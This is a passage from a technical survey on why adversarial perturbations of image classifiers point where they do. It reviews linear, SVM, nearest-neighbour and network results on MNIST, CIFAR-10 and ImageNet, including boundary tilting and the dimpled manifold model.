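More detailed labels can make a network more robust. Li and colleagues proved that when a network is trained on the cluster of each point instead of just one of two classes, each neuron learns a single cluster centre. The resulting classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$, which is the best possible. They also tested real images, merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and sorting MNIST digits into odd and even. On both two-way tasks, networks trained with all ten labels were more robust than networks trained with two. Averaging over a broad class may therefore be part of why perturbations are short. The tests compared accuracy under attack and didn't measure the direction of the perturbations.

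A different activation function can have a similar effect. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) studied the same kind of clustered data but replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version. The neurons then tend to learn individual cluster centres even with two labels, and the network is robust. The data alone therefore don't determine the adversarial direction, because a ReLU network trained on the same points, with the same class means, is vulnerable along the signed sum of all centres.

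Even when training leads to a robust boundary, reaching it can take extremely long. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, reduced the problem to two neurons and two training points on a line, at -1 and 1. Gradient descent moves the boundary toward the midpoint, but for almost all starting weights the remaining error shrinks only like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A line has only one direction toward the other class, so this result affects the perturbation's length and not its direction. But it means that a real network's boundary can be far from the halfway point that the nearest-sample drawing assumes, even with one sample in each class.

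## Handwritten digits: linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers

The Gaussian formulas need the class distributions, but for real images we have only samples. MNIST is a good first set of real images because even very simple classifiers do well on it. Linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers each make a simple account of the adversarial direction nearly true by construction, though both accounts need corrections. A linear classifier has one adversarial direction for all images of a class, and with enough regularisation (a penalty on large weights) that direction is the difference between the class means. A nearest-neighbour classifier's training images completely determine its boundary.

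### The nearest centroid classifier and the deviation angle

The nearest centroid classifier gives an image the label of the closer class mean, which is the average of all images in the class. With two classes, the boundary is flat and perpendicularly bisects the line between the means. The shortest adversarial perturbation of every image in class $s$ therefore runs along $\mu_t - \mu_s$, so the class-mean account is exactly true for this classifier.

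Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, measured other linear classifiers against this one. They began with the conditions under which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples at all, and for this they used the mirror image of $x$, its reflection through the boundary:

$$m(x) = x - 2\,d(x)\,c$$

Here $c$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary and $d(x)$ is the signed distance from $x$ to the boundary. The classifier assigns the mirror image $m(x)$ to the other class with the same confidence as it assigned $x$ to the first. If the mirror images of one class all belong to the other, the perturbation has changed what the image shows, so it is not adversarial. Tanay and Griffin built such a case from images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white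 in the other. A linear classifier trained on these images ignored the noise, and reflecting an image through its boundary turned a black right half white.

A reflected 3 is not usually a good 7, so for digits they needed a measure of degree. They defined adversarial strength by reflecting the source-class mean and comparing two distances:

$$\arctan\left(\frac{\|\mu_t - m(\mu_s)\|}{\|\mu_s - m(\mu_s)\|}\right)$$

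The strength is zero if the reflection of $\mu_s$ lands on $\mu_t$, and it approaches a right angle as the boundary gets close to $\mu_s$. Suppose the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means, and let $\delta$ be the angle between $c$ and the line joining them. If the means are a distance $D$ apart, the numerator is $D\sin\delta$ and the denominator is $D\cos\delta$, so the strength is $\delta$. Tanay and Griffin call $\delta$ the deviation angle. $\cos\delta$ is the cosine similarity between the classifier's adversarial direction and the difference between the class means, which we want for testing the class-mean account.

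The angle also determines how short perturbations are. In a follow-up, Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, showed that for two classes of equal size the average distance from the training images to the boundary is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\mu_t - \mu_s\|\cos\delta$$

if misclassified images count as negative distances. No linear classifier can have a larger average distance than the nearest centroid classifier, and a deviation angle near 90 degrees makes the average almost zero.

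### Tilting the boundary without changing the labels

A large deviation angle need not cost accuracy, because boundary tilting toward a direction of low variance changes few labels. Tanay and Griffin calculated how few for normally distributed data. If $v$ is the variance in the tilt direction, $v'$ the variance in the direction the boundary originally relied on, and the tilt goes from angle $\theta_1$ to angle $\theta_2$, the share of points whose label changes is

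$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v}{v'}}\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v}{v'}}\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

In their example, the variance ratio is one in a million, and the boundary tilts from 9 to 81 degrees. Only 0.2% of the labels change, and none would change if the variance in the tilt direction were zero. If the boundary originally separated the classes along the line between their means and tilts in a direction perpendicular to that line, the average distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth of what it was.

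The boundary between the two thin Gaussian streaks in the previous section was also tilted, but that tilt greatly increased accuracy. Tanay and Griffin distinguish these cases by defining three types of adversarial example. Type 0 affects the nearest centroid classifier. Type 1 affects classifiers that deviate from it by no more than the most accurate linear classifier does, so the tilt that makes them vulnerable may also make them more accurate. Type 2 affects classifiers that tilt further without becoming more accurate on new data.

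### Support vector machines on 3s and 7s

The experiments used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places a flat boundary with the widest possible margin (the empty strip on either side). The soft-margin version lets some training images fall inside the strip or on the wrong side of the boundary. The parameter $C$ sets how heavily it penalises these violations, and a small $C$ means strong regularisation.

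Tanay and Griffin first tested whether high dimension alone causes adversarial examples. They trained one SVM to tell 3s from 7s at the usual 28 by 28 pixels and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200, with a little random noise on every pixel. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. To make the SVMs misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. People can easily see such a change, and it was no less visible with fifty times as many pixels. They concluded that high dimension alone does not cause adversarial examples. This is compatible with the cloud calculations, in which extra dimensions mattered because each added its own variation. Enlarging a digit adds many pixels but, apart from the noise, very little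 new variation.

At this setting, the SVM's weights looked roughly like an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted. Tanay and Griffin then varied $C$ from $10^{-5}$ to 10 in seven steps, which left the class means unchanged. With the strongest regularisation, the deviation angle was 0.048 of a right angle (about 4 degrees), so the weights had a cosine of 0.997 with the difference between the class means. With weak regularisation, the angle rose to 0.92 of a right angle (83 degrees) and the cosine fell to 0.13.

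The test error was lowest at an intermediate value, $C = 10^{-2}$. For larger values, the training error approached zero while the test error rose, which usually indicates overfitting. The angle grew almost linearly with the logarithm of $C$, so we can interpolate an angle of roughly 44 degrees at the best setting, which has a cosine of about 0.7. Even for a well-tuned linear classifier on two digits, the class means therefore account for only about half of the direction's squared length.

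The part of the SVM's direction perpendicular to the class-mean line also changed as $C$ increased. Tanay and Griffin sorted the perpendicular directions by how much the training digits vary along them. Up to the best value of $C$, the SVM deviated mainly into directions of high variance, and at the best value it used each group of directions roughly in proportion to its spread. Above that value, directions of low variance dominated and the weights began to look like random noise. The SVM never tilted into directions along which the training digits do not vary at all, because overfitting requires some variation to fit.

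The 2018 follow-up explains why strong regularisation makes the class means set the boundary's direction. An SVM's loss for a training image depends on the image's distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector. If the weight vector is short, even correctly classified images lie within the range where the loss falls steadily with distance. Every training image then has the same influence, and the loss is lowest for the boundary with the largest average distance from the images, which has a deviation angle of zero. If the weight vector is long, only the misclassified images contribute to the loss, and training adjusts the boundary to fit them.

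In *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, Carmichael and Marron (2017) proved that the SVM's direction is exactly the difference between the class means if the two classes have the same number of images and $C$ is below a threshold that depends on the diameter of the data. If the classes differ in size, the direction is only close to that difference. They also note that the SVM's direction always runs from a weighted average of one class to a weighted average of the other. The strongest regularisation weights all images equally, and the weakest gives weight only to those at the margin. The direction of a weakly regularised SVM therefore depends on individual training images, but these are the ones nearest the boundary rather than the ones nearest the attacked input, and the direction is still the same for every input.

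A few training images can greatly change the direction of a linear classifier's perturbations. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their black-and-white training images with pure noise, which no classifier can label better than by chance. A soft-margin SVM mostly ignored the corrupted images and stayed within 3 degrees of the class-mean direction. A hard-margin SVM, which must classify every training image correctly, deviated from that direction by 87 degrees. Although this classifier was linear, its perturbations were barely visible and looked like noise, much like those of deep networks.

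The result also depends on how the pixels are scaled before training. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digit data in two standard ways, once so that every pixel had the same variance and once so that every principal direction did (PCA whitening). The test errors were 1.2% and 1.5%, slightly lower than without rescaling. In the original pixel space, however, the deviation angles were 0.95 and 1.00 of a right angle. After whitening, a perturbation of length around $10^{-18}$ was enough to change the classification, because whitening amplified tiny variances that rounding errors had left in directions that should have had none. A strongly regularised SVM finds the class-mean direction in the coordinates it is trained on, and that direction can be almost useless for predicting the perturbation direction in pixel space.

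### Using the class means as an attack

We can push images along the difference between the class means and see whether the label changes, without measuring the classifier's own direction. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues did this for 3s and 7s in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). The attacker needs the average images but no access to any model. They moved every test digit a Euclidean distance of 4 toward the other class, which left a faint trace of the other digit in some images but didn't make the correct label hard to see.

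| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy after the shift | Cosine between the last layer's weights and the class-mean difference in feature space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 |

The shift fooled the first three models on at least about half of the digits, but it fooled the convolutional network, the most accurate model, on only 24%. With all ten digits, Tramèr and colleagues moved each pixel by 0.3 according to the sign of the difference between two class means. Accuracy fell to 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional one. They also tried the method on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for malware detection. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of the 1,000 yes-or-no features reduced accuracy from above 94% to 65% for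 a linear model and 72% for a network.

To explain when the shift works, they wrote every model as a linear classifier with weights $w$ on top of some features $\phi(x)$. For a network, these are the activations of the last hidden layer. One requirement is that $w$ has a positive cosine $\Delta$ with the class-mean difference in feature space, and the last column of the table shows that all four models meet it. The other is that a shift along the class means in pixel space should arrive in feature space as a shift along the class means there. Let $\delta_\phi$ be half the class-mean difference in feature space and $\delta_\phi^\perp$ a vector of the same length perpendicular to it. The effect of a pixel shift $r$ is then

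$$\phi(x + r) - \phi(x) = \alpha\,\delta_\phi + \beta\,\delta_\phi^\perp$$

The theorem requires that the average of $\alpha$, counted as positive toward the wrong class, is at least

$$1 + \frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}|\beta|$$

and that $\Delta$ is much larger than the model's error rate. Then the shift fools the model on at least some inputs. A linear model on raw pixels has $\beta = 0$, so the condition says only that the shift must be at least half the distance between the class means. Tramèr and colleagues report that the quadratic model and the fully connected network also met the condition and that the convolutional network did not. Their proof is slightly too generous, however. It assumes that the cosine of $w$ with $\delta_\phi^\perp$ is at most $1-\Delta$, whereas it can be as large as $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$. The true condition is therefore stricter for the nonlinear models,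 though this doesn't affect the measured accuracies.

The success of a class-mean shift is weaker evidence for the class-mean account than it seems, because a long enough perturbation can fool a network even if it agrees only loosely with the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues also searched for mutually perpendicular adversarial perturbations of length up to 5, and found an average of 44 per image on a fully connected network for all ten digits. By their lemma, at most $1/a^2$ perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least $a$ with the gradient, so 44 directions correspond to a cosine of about 0.15. The shortest perturbations they found for such a network averaged 1.64, so a shift of 4 along the class means that fools a network about half the time is probably in a usable direction but not the best one.

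They also constructed a dataset in which the class means don't capture the feature that distinguishes the classes. They set two pixels at the centre of each image to have opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7, so the product of the two pixels identifies the digit perfectly. A linear model can't use a product, so it continued to rely on the shape of the digit, and ordinary gradient perturbations still fooled it. The quadratic model relied on the product, and changing whether the two signs matched fooled it. Neither kind of perturbation fooled the other model, although more than 60% of gradient perturbations had transferred between the two models on the unmodified digits.

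If both sign patterns are equally common within each class, the two pixels average to zero for both 3s and 7s, so the difference between the class means does not include the feature that the quadratic model uses. The adversarial direction also varies between images of the same class, because the change that reverses the sign of the product depends on the pixels' current signs. The class distributions differ in how the two pixels are related, not in their averages. This is consistent with BenShmuel's global-difference account but not with the class-mean account.

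### Classifiers made of nearest neighbours

A $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN) stores the training images and gives a new image the most common label among the $k$ closest ones. For $k = 1$, each training image has a Voronoi cell, the region of pixel space closer to it than to any other training image, and the decision boundary consists of walls between these cells (*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, 2018). For larger $k$, each possible set of $k$ neighbours has its own convex region (*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, 2019). The training images therefore determine the boundary directly, without learned weights.

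For $k = 1$, the shortest perturbation that changes the label does not always point straight at a training image. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) claimed that it could be found by moving the image in a straight line toward each training image of another class and keeping the shortest move that changes the label. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) disproved this claim by showing that the move found this way can be longer than the shortest perturbation by any factor.

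Each wall lies halfway between two training images, $z$ from the target class and $s$ from the source class, and is perpendicular to the line from $s$ to $z$, so the shortest way across it from $x$ is along $z - s$. The direction from $x$ to $z$, $z - x$, is the same only if $x$ lies on the line through $s$ and $z$.

In general, the perturbed image must end up closer to $z$ than to every source-class image $s_i$. Wang and colleagues looked for the shortest $\delta$ that satisfies all these conditions for a given $z$, and then took the best $z$. The solution always has the form

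$$\delta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(z - s_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

In a sample of these problems on MNIST, only about 50 of some 7,600 coefficients were above zero on average. If we divide by the sum of the coefficients, the direction is one target image minus a weighted average of about 50 source-class images. This matches the nearest-sample account on the target side and a local version of the class-mean account on the source side. The plain nearest-sample direction $z - x$ also includes the difference between $x$ and that weighted average, which does not help cross the boundary.

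The table gives average perturbation lengths for 100 correctly classified test images. Fashion-MNIST has pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. For $k = 9$, the nearest-sample path leads to a cluster of five images. Only lower and upper bounds on the shortest length are known for $k = 9$ and for the two-digit task at $k = 1$.

| Path | MNIST, $k=1$ | Fashion-MNIST, $k=1$ | 0s against 8s, $k=1$ | 0s against 8s, $k=9$ |
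|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 1.49 | 1.13 | 2.27 to 2.49 | 2.18 to 3.79 |
| Straight toward nearby target images | 1.85 | 1.45 | 2.89 | 4.17 |
| Straight toward a class mean | 4.56 | 4.18 | 5.28 | 5.18 |

On MNIST, the straight path to a nearby target image was 24% longer than the minimum, and the path to the class mean was three times the minimum. If the boundary were flat, the cosines between these paths and the best direction would be about 0.81 and 0.33. When Wang and colleagues considered only the nearest target image but allowed the path to take the best direction, the average length was 1.53, almost the minimum. So the nearest target image is usually the right one to consider, but the best direction doesn't point straight at it.

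The advantage of nearby images over the class mean shrinks as the number of neighbours, $k$, grows. For 0s against 8s, the path to the class mean was 1.8 times as long as the path to nearby images at $k = 1$, but only 1.2 times as long at $k = 9$. This is expected, because an image must gain several target-class neighbours at once, and their average is closer to the class mean than a single image is.

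Sitawarin and Wagner used a much larger $k$, 75, and tried three attacks on a kNN classifier that labelled 95.7% of clean digits correctly. Moving each digit toward the closest class mean reduced accuracy to 5.9%, and the successful perturbations had an average length of 8.61. Moving it toward the average of 38 neighbouring images of another class reduced accuracy only to 78.3%, with an average length of 8.60. The third attack used gradients from a smoothed version of the classifier to pull the digit toward many target-class images without following a straight line. It reduced accuracy to 9.9%, with an average length of 6.57.

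The class mean beat the nearest samples by a wide margin here, which seems odd for a classifier built from nearest samples. Sitawarin and Wagner attribute this to how they chose the 38 images. They started from the closest image of another class and added further images of that class around it. The closest image to a 4 might be a 9 that looks much like a 4 and may well be surrounded by 4s. Most of the 75 nearest images can then still be 4s, even at the end of the path. The class mean probably lies deeper in the target class. At large $k$, then, "the nearest samples" do not define a single direction, and poorly chosen samples can work worse than the class mean.

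The perturbation lengths of 8.61 and 6.57 are also much longer than necessary for smaller $k$, partly because the attacks were crude. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved the gradient attack by pushing the digit away from nearby images of its own class as well as pulling it toward the target class. They also updated both sets of images during the search and started some searches from nearby images of other classes. At $k = 5$ on MNIST, the average length fell from 3.32 with the old attack to 2.19 with the new one. For 3s against 5s at $k = 1$, where they could compute the true minimum of 2.48, the new attack reached 2.75 and the old one 3.43. The better attack uses both groups of images that appear in the exact solution of Wang and colleagues.

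### Why networks on photographs differ

On MNIST, an ordinary network's shortest adversarial perturbations are only moderately shorter than those of a nearest-neighbour classifier. In the 2020 comparison, their average Euclidean length was 1.40 for a small convolutional network and 2.19 for kNN with $k = 5$. After adversarial training, the same network's average rose to 2.83. Perturbation length on MNIST is therefore weak evidence for either account.

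The two classifiers differ more clearly when the change to each pixel is limited. Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on MNIST. Under attack, the error rate of a convolutional network rose from 1.1% to 81.7%, while that of the classifier with $k = 1$ rose from 3.4% to 27.1%. The 27.1% is exact because they could check every permitted perturbation. If both figures refer to the same digits, then for at least 55% of them the network misclassifies the attacked image even though the closest training image still has the correct label. On these digits, the network's boundary is well short of the halfway point between neighbours, although the perturbation might still lean toward the target-class neighbours. The corresponding minimum on Fashion-MNIST is only 4%, so the comparison shows little there.

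Tramèr and colleagues measured how far each MNIST digit had to move toward the closest test image of another class before its predicted label changed. They tested logistic regression, an SVM and a fully connected network. For logistic regression, the distance was about 4 units. In all three models, it was shorter than the distance in a random direction but longer than in the adversarial direction, so the direction an attack finds is not the one toward the closest image.

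The nearest-neighbour classifier is a poor stand-in for a network on photographs. Wang and colleagues point out that it has a high error rate on clean images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A network that classifies these images well must have a very different boundary, so we can learn little about that boundary from the fact that the nearest samples determine a kNN classifier's.

The linear result is also limited because a network's gradient, unlike a linear classifier's, changes from image to image. In 2018, Tanay and Griffin tested whether strong regularisation still helps in a network. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, once with a low penalty on its weights and once with a high one. The high penalty reduced the test error from 1.6% to 1.2% and made the perturbations larger and more visually meaningful. They did not measure the cosine between the perturbations and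 the class means. In their experience, the benefit shrank as models became more nonlinear, and they write that the situation is more complicated for deeper networks and harder datasets.

Class means are probably also less informative for photographs. MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so the average 3 is still recognisable. Cats appear in any position and against any background, so a pixel-by-pixel average loses most of the features that identify them.

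In 2016 Tanay and Griffin suggested that perturbations of deep networks are type 2 and arise because the boundary tilts to fit noise in the training set. They do look like type 2 perturbations, but they also transfer between networks trained on different images, which is evidence against overfitting here too. The boundary may instead tilt to use low-variance features that help classify new images, as with the two Gaussian streaks.

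Directions of low variance also matter for the comparison with nearest-neighbour classifiers. According to *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, when training images densely cover the image manifold, their Voronoi cells are elongated perpendicular to it, so an image can move some way off the manifold without changing its nearest training image. Ordinary training does not force a network's decision boundary to extend perpendicular to the manifold in the same way.

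## Perturbations on and off the image manifold

Shamir and colleagues expect a network's boundary to lie almost flat against the image manifold, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier's boundary stays some distance from it. Their dimpled manifold model, first posted in June 2021, is the most detailed version of the off-manifold account. Its central claim is that adversarial perturbations run roughly perpendicular to the manifold, which we can measure.

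### The dimpled manifold model

The model is easiest to picture with images that vary in only two ways and so form a flat sheet, set halfway up a cube. Red and blue points alternate on the sheet like the squares of a chessboard. A network could separate the colours with vertical walls along the edges of the squares, and the shortest path across a wall would run along the sheet toward points of the other colour. Shamir and colleagues argue that training instead produces a boundary almost parallel to the sheet, which dips just below the red points and rises just above the blue ones. A red point can then cross the boundary by moving a tiny distance down, off the sheet, where there are no images.

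They explain this by what happens early in training. Suppose the random boundary of an untrained network passes well above the sheet in some region. The network gives every point in that region the same label, so it misclassifies the points of one colour. Updates come mostly from these misclassified points, and each update pulls the boundary down toward them. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, points of the other colour pull it up. This clinging phase ends with the boundary very close to the sheet. In the slower dimpling phase, the network bends the boundary to the correct side of each point. If the network's scores change steeply perpendicular to the sheet, shallow dimples are enough, and these are easier to learn than tight bends within the sheet. The same steepness makes adversarial perturbations short.

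In the dimpled manifold model, height carries no information about class, because every image has the same height. With the two thin Gaussian streaks, by contrast, the low-variance direction separated the classes best. Unlike the global-difference account, the off-manifold account does not require the classes to differ at all along the adversarial direction.

In the cube, only one direction is perpendicular to the sheet. If CIFAR-10 images lie on a 128-dimensional manifold, there are 2,944 perpendicular directions, and the model doesn't specify which of them a network will use. Shamir and colleagues list transfer between networks as the main open problem and hope the common shape of the manifold will help explain it.

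To show the two phases, they trained a small two-layer network on points on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. In both cases, the boundary moved close to the data within a few epochs (passes through the training set) and then bent around the points. By the end of training, the gradients were almost perpendicular to the line or plane. For CIFAR-10, they tracked the average distance from the test images to the boundary, which fell quickly during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This supports the model only weakly, because the distance was small even before training and does not show which way the boundary faces.

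### Splitting a perturbation into two parts

Testing the claim about direction on real images requires knowing where the manifold is. Shamir and colleagues approximated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image $x$ into a short code and then reconstructs an image $x'$ from the code. With a code of $k$ numbers, the possible reconstructions form a surface of at most $k$ dimensions. They changed each number in the code slightly, one at a time, and recorded how the reconstruction changed. These $k$ changes span a flat approximation $M$ of the manifold near $x'$.

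They then computed a perturbation $d$ with PGD under a Euclidean limit and projected it onto $M$. The result is the on-manifold part, and the rest is the off-manifold part. Their main measurement is the norm ratio

$$R = \frac{\|d\|}{\|\mathrm{Proj}_M(d)\|}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the perturbation lies entirely within the approximated manifold, and a large ratio means that it is nearly perpendicular. But a random direction is also nearly perpendicular to a manifold of low dimension. For a $k$-dimensional manifold in $n$ dimensions, its expected ratio is about $\sqrt{n/k}$, so a perturbation's ratio must exceed this value to show that it is closer to perpendicular than a random direction would be.

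They also measured how much of the change in the network's scores remained when they added only the on-manifold part. The table gives both results. Each share of squared length is $1/R^2$, where $R$ is the corresponding ratio.

| Dataset | $k$ and $n$ | Norm ratio | Ratio for a random direction | On-manifold share of squared length | Share for a random direction | Effect of the on-manifold part alone |
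|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.68 | 7 | 7.4% | 2.0% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.5 | 6.48 | 3.3% | 2.4% | 2% |

Only CIFAR-10 exceeds the chance ratio, and only slightly. On MNIST and ImageNet, the perturbations lie closer to the approximated manifold than random directions do. The angle between perturbation and manifold is 74 to 80 degrees across the three datasets, compared with 78 to 82 degrees for a random direction. The perturbations are therefore almost perpendicular to the manifold, as the model predicts, but we would expect the same of nearly any direction.

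Shamir and colleagues suggest that the ratio is low on MNIST because a linear classifier can already separate its classes well, so a network has little need to use the perpendicular directions. If so, the ratio should rise relative to chance as the task gets harder. It rises from 0.53 times chance on MNIST to 1.14 times on CIFAR-10, but falls to 0.85 times on ImageNet, the hardest of the three.

The last column adds little information, although the authors treat it as evidence that the networks rely mainly on off-manifold changes. Close to an image, a network's scores change almost linearly, and the most effective perturbation follows the gradient. The on-manifold part of such a perturbation always accounts for $1/R^2$ of the effect. This formula gives 7.4%, 3.2% and 3.3%, close to the measured 8%, 4% and 2%.

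### Attacks along the manifold

In another experiment, they restricted PGD by projecting the gradient before every step, either onto the approximated manifold or onto the directions perpendicular to it. The on-manifold attack needed perturbations about four to six times as long as those of the unrestricted attack, while the off-manifold attack needed almost no extra length.

The norm ratio again predicts nearly all of this result, so it supports the model less strongly than it appears to. If the scores are linear near the image, an attacker restricted to the manifold can use only the part of the gradient that lies along it. That part is $R$ times shorter than the whole gradient, so the perturbation must be $R$ times as long as an unrestricted one. An attacker restricted to the perpendicular directions needs a perturbation only $1/\sqrt{1 - 1/R^2}$ times as long as an unrestricted one.

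| Dataset | Unrestricted attack | On-manifold attack | Linear prediction | Random subspace of equal dimension | Off-manifold attack | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 3.68 | 3.72 | 7.07 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 1.87 | 1.68 | 1.47 | 0.305 | 0.305 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.849 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.152 | 0.152 |

The column for a random subspace shows how long the perturbation would have to be if the attacker could use only $k$ random directions. On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to the manifold requires a somewhat longer perturbation than restricting it to random directions. On MNIST and ImageNet, it requires a shorter one. Most of the gap between on-manifold and off-manifold attacks therefore arises because there are 23 to 48 times as many directions off the manifold as on it.

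The images from these attacks are more informative than the lengths of the perturbations. When Shamir and colleagues restricted the attack to the manifold, it turned a 7 into a 9 by adding a loop at the top, and an aeroplane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings. Even in an unrestricted attack, the small on-manifold part of the perturbation resembled the target class. In one example, it coloured the grass around an aeroplane blue, like the sea around a ship. An ordinary perturbation may therefore have a component, with a few per cent of its squared length, that points toward the target class in a way people can recognise. This is compatible with the small positive cosines we would expect between perturbations and nearby target-class images.

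The noisy look of the rest is weaker evidence than it seems. Shamir and colleagues point out in a later version of the paper that it depends on the norm. A per-pixel limit makes otherwise faint changes in the background as strong as those on the object, whereas a perturbation with a Euclidean limit often follows the object's outline, with a halo around it.

### How good is the approximated manifold?

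The measurements also depend on whether the autoencoder found the right directions. The average Euclidean distance between its reconstructions and the original images was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, or about 2, 26 and 260 times the length of the perturbations. The flat approximation describes the surface around the reconstruction, and how well it describes the area around the real image is uncertain.

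The paper also reports mean squared errors of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0001. If these are averages per pixel value, the average distances can be at most 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9, which contradicts the larger distances reported beside them. Even these limits would exceed the length of the perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The norm ratio is close to chance on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as it would be if the autoencoder had picked directions unrelated to the true manifold. We therefore can't tell whether the manifold makes no special difference to the networks or the approximation is too rough to show one. The recognisable birds and ships suggest that the autoencoder did capture some real structure. But Shamir and colleagues trained it on only two classes from each dataset (aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, goldfish and white sharks from ImageNet), and its 128 and 3,584 dimensions are far above the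 estimates of intrinsic dimension by Pope and colleagues. Shamir and colleagues note that too large a $k$ makes the ratio too small, but it also lowers the chance ratio. With 20 dimensions for CIFAR-10, even a random direction would have a ratio of 12.4.

A more basic problem is that the direction from one image to another is not tangent to the manifold unless the two are very close, and natural images have no very close neighbours. On a circle, for example, the arrow from one point to another a quarter turn away has half its squared length perpendicular to the circle at the starting point. The arrows between the concentric spheres in 500 dimensions were far from tangent for the same reason. A perturbation can therefore be perpendicular to the manifold at $x$ and still point partly toward distant images of the target class. Testing the nearest-sample account requires comparing the perturbation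 with $z_1 - x$ directly, which neither version of the paper does.

### Datasets with a known manifold

Experiments on synthetic data don't need the autoencoder, because the researchers know the manifold exactly. In the 2021 version, Shamir and colleagues drew random codes of 128 numbers, divided them into two classes with a flat boundary, and turned them into inputs with 3,072 values. They then measured the norm ratio for a single PGD step, which would be 4.9 by chance.

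When the mapping from codes to inputs was linear, the ratio was 1.0001, so the perturbations lay almost exactly within the manifold. The ratio was 32.8 when the mapping included trigonometric functions and 18.1 when it included polynomials. These two nonlinear results are the clearest evidence for the model, since the perturbations avoided the manifold far more than random directions would. The linear result also shows that low-dimensional data don't produce the effect by themselves. Shamir and colleagues argue that dimples offer no benefit when the manifold and the boundary within it are both flat. The manifold of natural images is surely not flat, yet the ratios measured for natural images are nowhere near 18. Either the autoencoder hides the effect or networks trained on photographs behave quite differently from those trained on these artificial inputs.

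Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a dataset closer to a real visual task. Each image shows a curve, and the network must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A short list of numbers determines the curve, and a program computes the correct label, so the researchers could change the numbers, redraw the curve and check whether the correct label had changed. Every image made this way lies on the manifold.

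A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million such images reached 98.75% accuracy. A pixel attack with a Euclidean length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced this to 12.86%. An attack on the underlying numbers never reduced it below 94.8% at any of the nine sizes tried, the largest of which was 256 times the smallest. The two kinds of attack use different units, so we can't compare their lengths. But larger steps along the manifold didn't help the attacker, because they often changed the true label as well or produced curves that were easier to classify.

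Kindermans and Staats also estimated how far each curve was from one with the opposite true label. Of the curves that the network got wrong without any attack, 53% were within the smallest distance tested, compared with 6% of all curves. Errors along the manifold also tended to be close to the true boundary. Pixel attacks, however, worked on almost any curve, including ones with a large and obvious crossing. After the network was trained with random pixel noise, pixel attacks also succeeded mainly on difficult curves.

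These results make a good case that the pixel attack depends on leaving the manifold. If the shortest perturbation led toward curves of the other class, it should have been easiest to find for curves already close to that class. But a random pixel change leaves the manifold too, and Kindermans and Staats didn't measure the angle between their perturbations and the manifold. Their experiment supports the off-manifold account of why attacks succeed, but not the specific shape of the dimpled boundary.

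### How far apart the classes are

The argument against the nearest-sample account also relies on the claim that images of other classes are far away compared with the length of a perturbation. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. They used four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a selection of ImageNet classes), and defined distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value (the $L_\infty$ norm).

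| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Common attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

These are the closest pairs in each dataset, after a few duplicates and very noisy images were removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Typical pairs are further apart. On CIFAR-10, a boundary halfway between a test image and the nearest training image of another class would be at least 0.110, or 28/255, from the test image. Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78%, and its accuracy fell to 0% under attack at 8/255. For essentially every image the network classifies correctly, the network's boundary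 is therefore less than a third as far away as the halfway point.

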